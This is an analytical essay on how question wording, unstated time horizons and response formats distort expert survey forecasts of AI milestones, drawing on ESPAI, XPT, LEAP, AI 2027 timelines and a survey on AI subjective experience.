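# How survey wording and unstated time horizons distort probabilities of AI milestones

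## What a probability question about AI has to specify

Researchers have surveyed AI specialists about the future of their field since at least 2009. They ask when machines will reach some milestone, or how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and journalists and governments quote the answers as expert opinion. Elicitation is the procedure for getting a person to express a belief as a number, a date or a word. A small change in the wording of the question or the form of the answer can move a forecast by decades.

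*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers to the October 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). One group forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. Another group forecast when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey calls full automation of labor (FAOL). Their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116. The 69-year gap is strange, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Anyone who quotes only one of these years as the view of AI researchers is therefore choosing one wording of the question over the other, perhaps without knowing it.

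### The five parts of a complete question

A question must specify five things if people's answers are to be comparable and checkable later. The first two are the event and the horizon, which is the date by which, or the period in which, the event must happen to count. The question must also specify the response format and any condition respondents should assume. Finally, it needs resolution criteria, which are the written rules for deciding afterward whether the event happened.

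Consider the question "How likely is it that AI will replace truck drivers?" A complete version is much longer. "Assume that no federal law bans driverless trucks. What is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that by the end of 2035 trucks with nobody on board will have driven more than half of US long-haul freight miles in some calendar year? The Department of Transportation's annual statistics will decide." Without any one of these parts, respondents have to supply it themselves:

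| Part | In the complete question | What respondents must otherwise guess |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Over half of US long-haul miles in a calendar year, with nobody on board | Whether "replace" means that trucks can drive themselves, or that drivers have lost their jobs |
| Horizon | By the end of 2035 | Five years, a working lifetime, or ever |
| Condition | No federal ban | Whether to lower the number to allow for hostile laws |
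| Response format | A percentage from 0 to 100 | Whether "quite likely" will do, and whether anyone wants decimals |
| Resolution criteria | The department's annual statistics | Whose count settles the matter, and whether a remote operator is a driver |

Two people who agree about everything to do with trucks could honestly answer the short question with 5% and 90%.

Tech Brew (2025) covered a survey in which 51% of AI researchers called artificial general intelligence inevitable, but the question gave no timeline. A researcher who expects it in 2030 and one who expects it in 2300 would both be counted in that 51%.

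ESPAI specified far more. It told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Those who forecast HLMI also had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The weak point is that some of the questions are hard to resolve. For 39 narrower tasks in the survey, "feasible" means that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. If a laboratory does the task, the answer is yes. But nobody can observe what laboratories could have done and did not, so a forecast of "not yet feasible" is very hard to confirm, and hard to grade with a scoring rule, a formula that rewards accurate probabilities.

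### A forecast as a curve

A belief about when an event will happen is a curve rather than a single number. This curve, the cumulative distribution, gives the probability that the event will have happened by each year. If T is the year the event happens, the curve is F(t) = P(T ≤ t).

Suppose a researcher puts the chance of some milestone at 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 80% by 2080, and thinks there is a 15% chance that it will never happen. The cumulative probability curve passes through those three points and levels off at 85%. It can never fall, because anything that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2045. Subtraction gives the probability for a period, so the chance that the milestone arrives after 2030 and by 2045 is 50% minus 10%, or 40%.

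This researcher could truthfully answer 10%, 50%, 80% or 85% if asked only whether the milestone "will" be reached. The survey date also matters. If 2030 passes without the milestone and the researcher learns nothing else, the chance of reaching it by 2045 becomes 0.40 / 0.90, or about 44%. A later survey can therefore produce a somewhat lower number even if nobody has changed their view of the technology.

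Surveys usually get points on the curve in one of two ways. In the fixed-years format, the designers choose the years and the respondent gives the probability of the event by each. In the fixed-probabilities format, the designers choose the probabilities and the respondent gives the year in which the curve reaches each. ESPAI used both formats, usually with horizons of 10, 20 and 50 years in the first and probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% in the second. A perfectly consistent respondent would describe the same curve either way. But the researcher in the example, whose curve levels off at 85%, could only answer the 90% item accurately with "never".

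Three points do not determine a whole curve, so Grace and colleagues fitted a curve from a standard family, the gamma distributions, to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The average curve for HLMI crosses 50% in 2047, which need not be a year that any respondent had in mind.

### How people arrive at an answer

Survey methodologists often divide answering a question into four steps, following a model that the psychologist Roger Tourangeau proposed in the 1980s. The respondent understands the question, recalls relevant information, forms a judgment, and fits that judgment to the answer scale. Wording can distort the result at every step.

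People misunderstand a question when the event is vague, when the horizon or a condition is missing, or when it contains a word such as "likely" that people interpret differently. Careful wording does not always prevent this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND that language models largely drafted, describes the FAOL forecast as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". The survey's definition explicitly rules out that requirement. RAND's review did not catch the mistake, so some of the researchers who filled in the questionnaire in a few minutes probably made it too.

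What respondents recall depends on what they have just been thinking about. Before the FAOL question, respondents had forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. They therefore had a hard case fresh in mind when they reached "all occupations", whereas the HLMI group had not answered those earlier questions.

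At the judgment step, most people have no stored figure for the year in which a milestone becomes 50% likely, so they make one up from whatever is at hand. They can start from the years or probabilities printed in the question. They may also neglect the time horizon at this step. Someone who mainly judges how believable a story sounds will give much the same probability for 10 years as for 50.

The last step, entering the answer, is mechanical, but it matters most for small risks. A person who believes the chance is one in a million, and faces a box that seems to require a whole percentage, must choose between 0%, which means impossible, and 1%, which is ten thousand times too high. Preset answer options raise similar problems because people must pick a range or phrase that may not match their view.

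The steps are a simplification, because people skip some and go back to others, and one feature of a question can affect several of them. For example, respondents who see a list of horizons that ends at 50 years may use the list as a starting point for their judgment and also infer that the survey's designers consider 50 years a long time.

Designers can test for some of this in advance. AI Impacts, which runs ESPAI, had test respondents explain aloud what they thought the questions meant and how they reached their answers, according to its *FAQ* on the survey's methods. This is a good way to catch misreadings, but it is probably a weaker check on the judgment step, because people seldom notice that a number on the page has influenced their answer.

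### Telling a framing effect from a disagreement

Two groups may give different forecasts because the people differ or because the questions do. Random assignment separates these explanations. Suppose a survey's designers toss a coin for each of 1,000 researchers and show one wording to those who get heads and another to those who get tails. Both groups will have about the same shares of optimists, pessimists, professors and company engineers. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording is responsible. Comparing two separate surveys cannot isolate the effect of wording, because the respondents and dates also differ.

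Some changes of wording make little difference. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a test using a question about how much society should prioritize AI safety research. Some respondents saw the definition of such research from earlier surveys, with four examples, while others saw it with a fifth example, about finding and reducing bias in AI models. The difference among 1,329 respondents was negligible (p = 0.56), so the team pooled the answers.

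Random assignment shows that the wording caused a gap between answers, but not that the gap is a mistake. People asked for the chance of rain tomorrow should give a different number from people asked for the chance of rain this week. A gap is a framing effect, in the strict sense, only if the two wordings are logically equivalent, so that a consistent person would give the same answer to both.

If one event is a special case of another, it cannot be more probable. ESPAI contains a test of this rule, although its designers did not present it as one. In 2023, 1,321 respondents gave the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. Another 661 gave the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would do so. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could end in disaster,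 so the second group's numbers should have been the same or lower. They were higher, with a median of 10% against 5% and a mean of 19.4% against 16.2%. Judging by the spread of answers that Grace and colleagues report, the gap between the means is about 2.7 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. The more specific wording may have made the disaster easier to picture, or some respondents may have read it as asking how likely extinction would be if humans could not control AI. Nobody saw both versions, so the inconsistency is between the two groups and no individual contradicted themselves.

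The gap between HLMI and FAOL passes the test less clearly, because only the HLMI question included the assumption of undisrupted science, and only the FAOL question followed a series of questions about particular jobs. Grace and colleagues therefore call the gap a framing effect only insofar as the two descriptions refer to the same event, and say they do not know what explains it.

### ESPAI, XPT and LEAP

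Much of the evidence on these effects comes from three very differently designed projects. ESPAI is a broad, one-off questionnaire. For the 2023 round, held October 5 to 24, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 15% took part. The 2022 round drew on two of those venues and had 738 respondents. Participants work alone for about 15 minutes. To keep the survey short, each person sees a random selection of the questions, which is why 1,714 people forecast HLMI in 2023 and 774 forecast FAOL. Each person answers in one format throughout, with either fixed years or fixed probabilities. The series began in 2016, and AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but its FAQ listed those results as "coming soon".

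In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which brought together 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. Both groups gave probabilities for short-run and long-run threats to humanity, first alone and then in teams. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic, above all about AI in the long run. Four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, did not materially change either group's forecasts. Since both groups answered the same questions, differences in wording cannot explain the gap. It is a real disagreement, or at least a difference in how the two groups turn their beliefs into numbers.

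The same institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed the same panel repeatedly since 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the surveys as monthly, each on its own theme. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), on AI in science, collected forecasts from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public between August 18 and September 15, 2025. The experts were computer scientists, economists, people in industry and staff of policy think tanks. One item asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Someone has to decide what counts as substantial help, so even a question with a numerical answer depends on its resolution criteria. The panel's main advantage is that it can put the same question to the same people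 again. In June 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported new answers to a question from the first wave, the first time the organizers had repeated one. A shift in forecasts is much easier to read as a change of mind when the same people answer the same wording a year apart.

The best-known findings from newer, large surveys of AI researchers are about worries and policy views rather than forecasts. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* draws on answers from more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries to the open question "What worries you most about AI?" The team said the replies show how researchers see the risks now and have no predictive power. A researcher may assign a 10% probability to an outcome without naming it as their main worry, so these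 replies cannot confirm or refute ESPAI's numbers. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on another survey, in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. A researcher could hold that policy view with a 2% estimate of catastrophe or a 50% one.

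## How the description of a milestone changes its forecast date

The 2023 ESPAI forecasts were 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. The same pair of questions also produced gaps of more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022, so the gap is not peculiar to the 2023 sample. AI Impacts assigned people to the questions at random, so the questions must have caused the gap.

### Every task and every occupation

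The task question defines HLMI as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The occupation question defines full automation of labor as the point at which, for any occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task better and ..." than people do, where "the task" refers to the occupation.

Read literally, full automation of labor should come first, or at the same time. If an occupation is one large task, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The reverse does not follow, because plenty of tasks belong to no occupation. It is also enough for FAOL that someone could build the machines, whereas HLMI needs machines that can already do the work. Respondents put the two in the opposite order in every survey, as the forecasts that Grace and colleagues list make plain:

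| Survey | Every task: 10% and 50% years | Every occupation: 10% and 50% years | Gap at 50% | Respondents (tasks, occupations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025, 2061 | 2036, 2138 | 77 years | 259, 97 |
| 2022 | 2029, 2060 | 2050, 2164 | 104 years | 461, 202 |
| 2023 | 2027, 2047 | 2037, 2116 | 69 years | 1,714, 774 |

(The journal version of the paper gives 2136 instead of 2138, which changes nothing of substance.)

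ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys, and the task forecast moved 13 years earlier. Asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the 2023 forecast by 69 years. Differences between groups of experts can also be smaller than the effect of wording. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) compares its 2016 survey with one by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who had asked an almost identical question about HLMI. Walsh's median was 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists, against 2057 for the machine learning researchers in the 2016 survey. Within the 2016 survey, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 44 years before those who had studied in North America. That gap is still much smaller than the 77 years between the task and occupation forecasts.

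The wording seems to stretch the whole timeline. Counting from 2023, the occupation forecast takes 14 years to reach 10% and the task forecast takes 4. For 50% the figures are 93 and 24. That is a factor of between three and a half and four at both points, and the 2022 answers give much the same factor. (In 2016 it was between two and three.)

The occupation date is also much less stable than the task date. It moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023. Among the half of respondents who named years for set probabilities, Grace and colleagues estimate the 2023 shift at 38 years, with a confidence interval from 13 to 62. The other half gave probabilities only up to 50 years ahead, so their forecasts beyond 2073 come entirely from a fitted curve. The 2116 date is best read as meaning only "probably not this century".

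### Four explanations and how to test them

The preprint by Grace and colleagues gives four possible explanations for the gap. The journal version keeps only the first two, both of which readers can see by comparing the questionnaires.

Only the task group was told to assume that science would continue undisturbed, so the occupation group may have allowed for wars, pandemics or bans. The task forecast is 10% for 2027 and 50% for 2047, so a straight line between them gives about 30% for 2037. The occupation forecast for 2037 is 10%. For a rough estimate of how much disruption would explain this gap, suppose the two events are really the same and a disruption would prevent the event altogether. If d is the chance of such a disruption by 2037, then 0.30 × (1 − d) = 0.10, and d is two in three. The average AI researcher probably did not expect that much disruption, so the missing assumption can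 explain only a small part of the gap. A survey could measure that part by adding the assumption to half of the occupation questionnaires and removing it from half of the task questionnaires.

Earlier questions may have affected the forecasts by drawing attention to the hardest cases. The occupation group had just forecast four named jobs and thought of one that would be among the last to be automated. If T₁, T₂, … are the years in which each occupation becomes automatable, full automation arrives in the latest of them, max(T₁, T₂, …). Someone asked about "every task" without those earlier questions may picture a fairly ordinary task instead.

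The 2023 answers partly support this explanation. Respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but 24 years to do every task better than human workers. The comparison is imperfect, since human workers had not solved such problems either. If the explanation is right, the earlier questions improved the occupation forecast, and respondents gave the 2047 task forecast carelessly. AI Impacts could test this by asking some people about all occupations without the earlier questions, and asking some of the task group to name the last task that machines will master.

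**Physical work.** Respondents may think of screen work when they read "task" and include jobs like plumbing and nursing when they read "occupation." If so, the gap should nearly vanish when both questions cover only work that a person can do entirely at a computer. The existing answers count against this explanation. Installing the wiring in a new house had one of the latest forecast dates of the 39 tasks, but respondents still expected it within 17 years. When the occupation group named jobs that would be among the last to be automated, the largest category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences, with 77.

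In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do the job of an AI researcher, which is mostly desk work. The median forecasts were 80 years for respondents educated in Europe, 109 for Asia and 124 for North America, while the overall forecast for every task was 45 years. The regional figures rest on fewer than a hundred people in total, but the differences are large. Since this question covers only one job, and a mostly desk-based one, neither physical work nor the word "all" can be the whole cause of the longer forecasts for occupations.

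Respondents may have forecast adoption, meaning when machines will replace workers, even though they were told to think about feasibility. The phrase "full automation of labor" invites that reading, and the RAND report on AGI forecasting made the same mistake. But the forecasts for individual jobs do not look like forecasts of adoption. In 2016 the median for truck drivers was 10 to 13 years, depending on region, which would be remarkably fast for replacing every driver but plausible for building a truck that can drive itself. A direct test would ask each person for two dates, one for when machines could do all jobs and one for when they will do nearly all of them. If respondents were confusing feasibility with adoption, asking for both dates should move the first one closer to the HLMI forecast.

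In the half of the survey that asked for probabilities by set years, the last horizon for HLMI was also 40 years instead of 50. This was a mistake from an earlier round that AI Impacts kept for consistency. It could have changed the answers in that half only slightly, if at all.

One experiment could test all four explanations. It would randomly vary five features of the questionnaire, each with two settings: the noun, the assumption about science, the lead-in questions, a note about physical work and a separate adoption question. This would produce 32 versions. With the 2,488 people who answered the two questions in 2023, each version would have only about 78 respondents, but each feature would still split the full sample into two groups of about 1,244. The experiment would also show whether the features interact, for example whether the lead-in questions matter only when the question is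 about occupations.

### The case that these are different events

Grace and colleagues have become more cautious about calling the two questions equivalent. Their paper on the 2016 survey called them "logically similar", and *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) called them "conceptually similar". In the 2025 journal article, they acknowledge that participants may "think of these as less closely connected".

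Participants who forecast 2047 for tasks and a much later date for occupations may not be contradicting themselves, because they may be reading "task" narrowly. In ordinary speech, a task is something one person can hand to another with instructions. A job also includes working out what needs doing, noticing that the instructions are wrong, and dealing with a customer who wants something nobody has written down. A hospital could own machines that beat its staff at every item on a list of duties and still be unable to run a ward with them.

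The definition covers "every" task, which includes deciding what to do next. But respondents answer the question as they understand it. If most of them were thinking only of tasks that people assign to machines, 2047 is their forecast for a smaller achievement than the definition describes, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the date when machines can do everything people do.

A third question in the survey asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come toward human level since they began working in it. Grace and colleagues report that projecting that rate forward gives a median of 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This is not clear evidence for the earlier date, because each projection covers only one research area, and anyone who thinks the hard part of a job is combining abilities would expect it to come out early.

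So part of the gap is probably a reasonable answer to a different question. I would not stretch this to all 69 years.

Anyone who held both views consistently would have to expect machines to do every well-specified task better and more cheaply than people for about two generations while some occupation still could not be automated. A few researchers may believe that, but the forecast changed by 48 years in one year, so it does not seem to reflect a settled belief.

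### How each clause moves the event

Three surveys have used the name "high-level machine intelligence" for three different events. AI Impacts adapted its definition from *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which reports a survey conducted in 2012 and 2013. *High-level machine intelligence*, which reports a survey of the public, uses its own definition.

| Survey | Work covered | Human standard | Cost limit |
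|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Most human professions | A typical human | None |
| Survey of the public | Almost all tasks that matter to today's economy | The median human today, at each task | None |
| ESPAI | Every task | Human workers | Cheaper than human workers |

Adding a requirement to a milestone can make its date later but never earlier. Grace and colleagues therefore expected surveys with looser definitions to produce earlier forecast dates, other things being equal.

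The effect of a cost limit depends on how fast machines get cheaper. According to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), LEAP's 2026 question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) allowed up to five times the human cost. Costs must halve about 2.3 times (log₂ 5) to fall from that limit to parity. Requiring parity would therefore delay the milestone by a little over two years if costs halve every year, or by nearly twelve years if they halve every five.

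The word "unaided" excludes systems that do most of the work and leave the rest to a person. A translation system that needs an editor for one page in fifty may already have changed the profession, but it would not meet the milestone. In work with many unusual cases, automating that last page could take longer than automating the other forty-nine.

Forecasters can easily misjudge a milestone that compares machines with humans, because its difficulty depends on which humans are meant. The median human has never performed surgery, so a machine could beat the median human at it and still be a terrible surgeon. Beating the median surgeon is much harder, and beating the best surgeon is harder still. ESPAI's phrase "human workers" presumably means people who do the work for a living, but it doesn't specify whether machines must beat the average worker or all of them.

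Deployment adds its own delay. In 2025 the State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted that AI agents would make more than 5% of a major retailer's online sales and that advertising spending on agents would reach $5 billion. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) marks this as a miss, while noting that the founder of one agent company had reported roughly $1 billion in annual transactions. A forecast that agents would be able to shop would have come true, but nobody had established that they shopped on the predicted scale.

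### Milestones in the forecasts of 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines this as an AI that the leading AI company would keep for its coding if it had to choose between AI and its human software engineers. The milestone is reached when the coding the company could get done with AI and no engineers is worth more than what it could get done with engineers and no AI. The company need not fire anyone, and using both may still be better than using AI alone. The milestone covers only coding at one company, and the forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

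| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These three people share a definition and a model, so their differences are mostly real disagreement.

Their simplest model also shows that a milestone's definition affects its forecast date more when progress is slower. The model tracks how many times faster AI makes software engineers. Kokotajlo puts this multiplier at 2 today and at 20 for an automated coder, and expects the excess over 1 to double every five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a forecast of May 2028. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, as the group's full model suggests, would add only three and a half months. With a doubling time of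 five years, the same change would add three and a half years.

A "superhuman AI researcher" is a more demanding milestone, because research includes deciding which experiments are worth running as well as writing the code for them. The project's forecasters expect the later stages to follow coding fairly quickly. *AI 2027* placed everything from full coding automation to superintelligence within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace this period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. The 2016 ESPAI respondents expected milestones to follow one another very differently, with AI research automated several decades after surgery.

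The last prediction for the coming year in *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) is, in full, "AGI 2027," and the predictions page doesn't define AGI. The other eight predictions each describe an event. One is that an autonomous AI team will beat human-led model research given equal time and computing power, which comes close to describing a superhuman researcher. Without a definition, readers can't tell whether AGI would require more or less than that. The report lists choosing experiments and knowing when to abandon a familiar approach as abilities that agents should develop next, but it doesn't connect them to AGI.

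Lee considers the prediction impossible to grade, but suggests that leaving AGI undefined might be the honest course, because nobody agrees on what it is and the choice of definition largely settles the date. This defense is too generous, because Benaich could have stated any definition and readers who preferred another could have adjusted for the difference.

### When two dates for AGI differ

Suppose milestone B requires everything that milestone A does and more. A consistent forecaster can't think B more likely than A to be reached by any year t, so F_B(t) ≤ F_A(t). Two forecasters who agree about everything could therefore publish different dates, one giving 2028 for A and the other 2045 for B. If the later date is for A, the easier milestone, either they disagree or the wording has distorted an answer.

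Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is November 2027. Lee reports that LEAP's experts give a median of 2050 for AGI, conditional on it arriving before 2100. LEAP's AGI must outperform leading experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, which makes it roughly the harder milestone, so the dates alone don't show a disagreement. But someone who accepted both dates would have to expect 22 years between the automation of coding and that of most other desk work, whereas in *AI 2027* superintelligence followed within a year of automated coding. Any disagreement is largely about how quickly everything else follows coding.

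Similar dates can also mislead. LEAP's 2050 is close to ESPAI's 2047, but LEAP's question sets a higher human standard, allows higher costs, and leaves out physical work. Reaching one milestone wouldn't necessarily mean reaching the other, so the similar dates are no evidence that the two groups agree. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to ask the same people about both milestones.

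Even a real disagreement about when AGI will arrive may make little difference to forecasts for the next year or two. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group predicted 2025 progress slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

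## Asking for a probability by a given year or a year for a given probability

The forecasts for tasks and occupations may differ partly because respondents had different events in mind, but that can't explain a difference between two groups who read the same description of an event and were only asked to answer in different forms. In the 2023 ESPAI, half of the respondents gave the probability of HLMI by set years, and their combined forecast reached 50% after 34 years, in 2057. The other half gave the years by which HLMI would reach set probabilities, and their combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040. Grace and colleagues weighted the two halves equally, so the published date of 2047 falls between two dates 17 years apart.

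That is more than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. But the format does not account for the whole move, because even the later of the two 2023 forecasts, at 34 years, is sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

Grace and colleagues also found the effect in their pilot studies and in every question about the date of a milestone in the 2016 survey. They note that other recent surveys about HLMI had asked for the year for a given probability. A fair comparison with those surveys therefore uses only the half of ESPAI respondents who answered in that format, because the combined date includes answers from the other format, which tend to be later.

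### One curve read in two directions

A consistent person's answers in the two formats lie on the same cumulative curve, F. A fixed-years question asks for the height F(t) at a given year t, and a fixed-probabilities question asks for the year t at which F(t) reaches a given p. *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles* (2016) describes the second task as complementary to the classical one of getting probabilities for given events. (A quantile is the value at which the curve reaches a given probability.)

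Since each ESPAI respondent saw only one format, the data can test consistency only between the two halves of the sample. A person gives HLMI at least a 50% chance by year 20 exactly when that person's 50% year is 20 or sooner:

F(20) ≥ 0.5 if and only if t₅₀ ≤ 20

AI Impacts assigned the formats at random. If the format doesn't affect answers, the share of one half who give a probability of at least 50% within 20 years should match, apart from random variation, the share of the other half who name 20 years or fewer for a 50% probability. The same goes for every other year and probability, so the median answers from the two formats should lie on a single curve. So should the answers of the most optimistic 15% of each half, and those of the most skeptical 15%. The raw answers are enough to check this, without fitting curves to them.

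### The raw answers for tasks and occupations

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the raw 2023 answers by format. These are the medians, in years from the survey:

| Milestone | Years named for 10%, 50% and 90% | Probabilities given for set years |
|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% by 10 years, 30% by 20, 50% by 40 |
| Every occupation (FAOL) | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% by 10 years, 2% by 20, 10% by 50 |

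For HLMI, the disagreement is clearest at 20 years, where both formats have an answer. The median is 50% for the group that named years and 30% for the group that gave probabilities. The first group put a 10% chance at 5 years and a 50% chance at 20, while the second group's answers put them at 10 and 40 years, twice as long in both cases. The gap in probability is wider at 40 years, where a straight line between the first group's answers for 20 and 50 years gives about 77%, compared with the second group's 50%.

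Skeptics' answers differ between the two formats by the same factor of two. Among people who named years, the 85th percentile for a 10% chance was 20 years. Among people who named probabilities, the corresponding skeptics, at the 15th percentile, gave only 4% by 20 years and reached 10% at 40. The format also shifts optimists' answers, but by less. They reach 50% after 7 years in one format and after 10 in the other.

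The medians for FAOL conflict less in relative terms. The group that named years put the 10% point at 40 years, and the group given fixed years put it at 50. By the same straight-line method, the first group's chance by year 50 is about 23%, compared with 10% for the second. The fixed-years questions went no further than 50 years, so the medians don't show whether the formats would disagree more about the 50% date.

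The optimists' answers are a little more informative because they reach higher probabilities within 50 years. At 10 years, both formats give a 10% chance. At 20 years, the optimists who named years are at 50%, while those who gave probabilities are at 30%. The gap then widens, with the first group reaching 90% at 35 years and the second only 60% at 50 years.

The effect also appears for nearer milestones. Of the people who named years for the job of retail salesperson, about 85% said the probability would reach 50% by 2043. If the wording made no difference, about 85% of the people who gave probabilities would have given at least 50% for 2043, but only about half did. Their median for 2073 was 90%, although more than 85% of the people who named years said the probability would reach 90% well before then.

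### A survey in which the two curves cross

ESPAI might suggest a simple rule, that asking for probabilities produces later forecasts. Another survey complicates it. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would exist that has subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. The survey ran in May 2024. Some respondents gave probabilities for 2024, 2034 and 2100, and others gave the years for 10%, 50% and 90%. The medians were:

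| Group | Years named for 10%, 50% and 90% | Probabilities given for 2024, 2034 and 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2030, 2050 and 2100 | 1%, 25% and 70% |
| US public | 2030, 2050 and 2075 | 5%, 30% and 60% |

Researchers who were asked to name years gave 2030 for a 10% probability and 2050 for 50%. A straight line between those answers gives 18% by 2034, lower than the 25% given by researchers who were asked for probabilities. By 2100, the researchers asked for probabilities had the lower figure, 70% compared with 90%.

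Dreksler and colleagues also fitted a curve to each person's answers, so the two formats can be compared in any year. Researchers' average probability for 2034 was 36% in the fixed-years format and 26% in the fixed-probabilities format. The averages were almost equal by 2050, at 49% and 52%, and by 2100 they were 66% and 77%. The public's curves crossed in the same way at about the same time.

Here the fixed-years format made the forecast flatter, so whether it looks earlier or later depends on the year. Researchers who named years for given probabilities put 70 years between their 10% and 90% points. In the fixed-years format, the median fitted curve passes 10% before 2030 and reaches only 87% by 2200, so the same range covers more than 170 years.

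Dreksler and colleagues tested whether the format changed people's 50% dates and found no significant difference (p = 0.88). The format still mattered, because the 50% point is the only part of the curve where the two formats give similar answers.

This survey asked about consciousness, and researchers may have much vaguer expectations about that than about automation. Its horizons were also far less evenly spaced than ESPAI's, so it does not overturn ESPAI's result. But it does rule out a general correction, such as doubling every date from the fixed-probabilities format.

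### What might cause the difference

The years listed in the fixed-years format might act as anchors, pulling respondents' own dates toward them. For FAOL, people who named years put the 50% point 70 years away, so anchoring on a list that ends at 50 years should have made the fixed-years group's forecasts earlier. Instead they were later. If the listed years do act as anchors, a stronger effect works against them.

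A direct test would ask some respondents about horizons of 10, 20 and 40 years and others about 10, 50 and 100. If the two groups gave different answers for 10 years, the other horizons on the list would be responsible.

Respondents who see three dates in a row may feel that their answers should rise steadily from low to high. That would raise small probabilities and lower large ones, flattening the curve, as happened in the survey on subjective experience. Answers would then depend on a date's position in the list as well as the date itself. A 10-year horizon came first in ESPAI, where the median for HLMI was 10%, and second in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, where researchers gave 25%. The surveys asked about different events, so this comparison is only weak evidence that position matters.

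ESPAI's answers are hard to reconcile with this habit. The people who named years for HLMI implied a probability of about 23% by year 10. If the people who were given years had spread their probabilities across the scale, their median for year 10 should have been at least that high, but it was 10%. For FAOL, their medians were 0%, 2% and 10%, all within the lowest tenth of the scale. People evidently don't spread their answers when they feel sure that an event is far off.

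All the medians in the two tables are round numbers except the 2% for FAOL and the 1% for subjective experience. Rounding makes the results jump between values, since a median of 20 years may reflect beliefs anywhere from 16 to 24. There is no obvious reason why it would produce later dates in one format than in the other.

People also use 50% to mean that they have no idea. Dreksler and colleagues collected some evidence of this by asking respondents to guess the median answer of AI experts. In the fixed-years format, the researchers' median guess for 2034 was 50%, twice the true figure of 25%. It is more likely that many wrote 50% because they had no idea what their colleagues thought than because they overestimated their colleagues' optimism. Such an overestimate should also have shown up in the other format, but researchers there guessed that their colleagues would put the 50% point in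 2049 or 2050, and the true median was 2050.

Respondents can answer 50% to mean "I have no idea" only when the survey asks for a probability. In the fixed-probabilities format, the survey supplies the 50% and asks for a year, so someone with no idea must come up with one, perhaps 2050.

Many people who give probabilities answer 0% or 100%. At least half of respondents gave FAOL a 0% chance within 10 years, and at least 15% gave it a 0% chance within 50 years. More than a quarter were certain that machines would be able to do the job of a retail salesperson by 2073. Some probably rounded away a small doubt, while others may have meant that the event was impossible or certain.

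People asked for a year have no comparable way to say that something will never happen. A few ESPAI respondents typed "never" or "infinity" anyway, and Grace and colleagues coded these answers as 100 million years. The average answer for a 90% chance of FAOL, the most demanding question in the set, was about 1 million years, so at most about 1% of respondents can have given such an answer.

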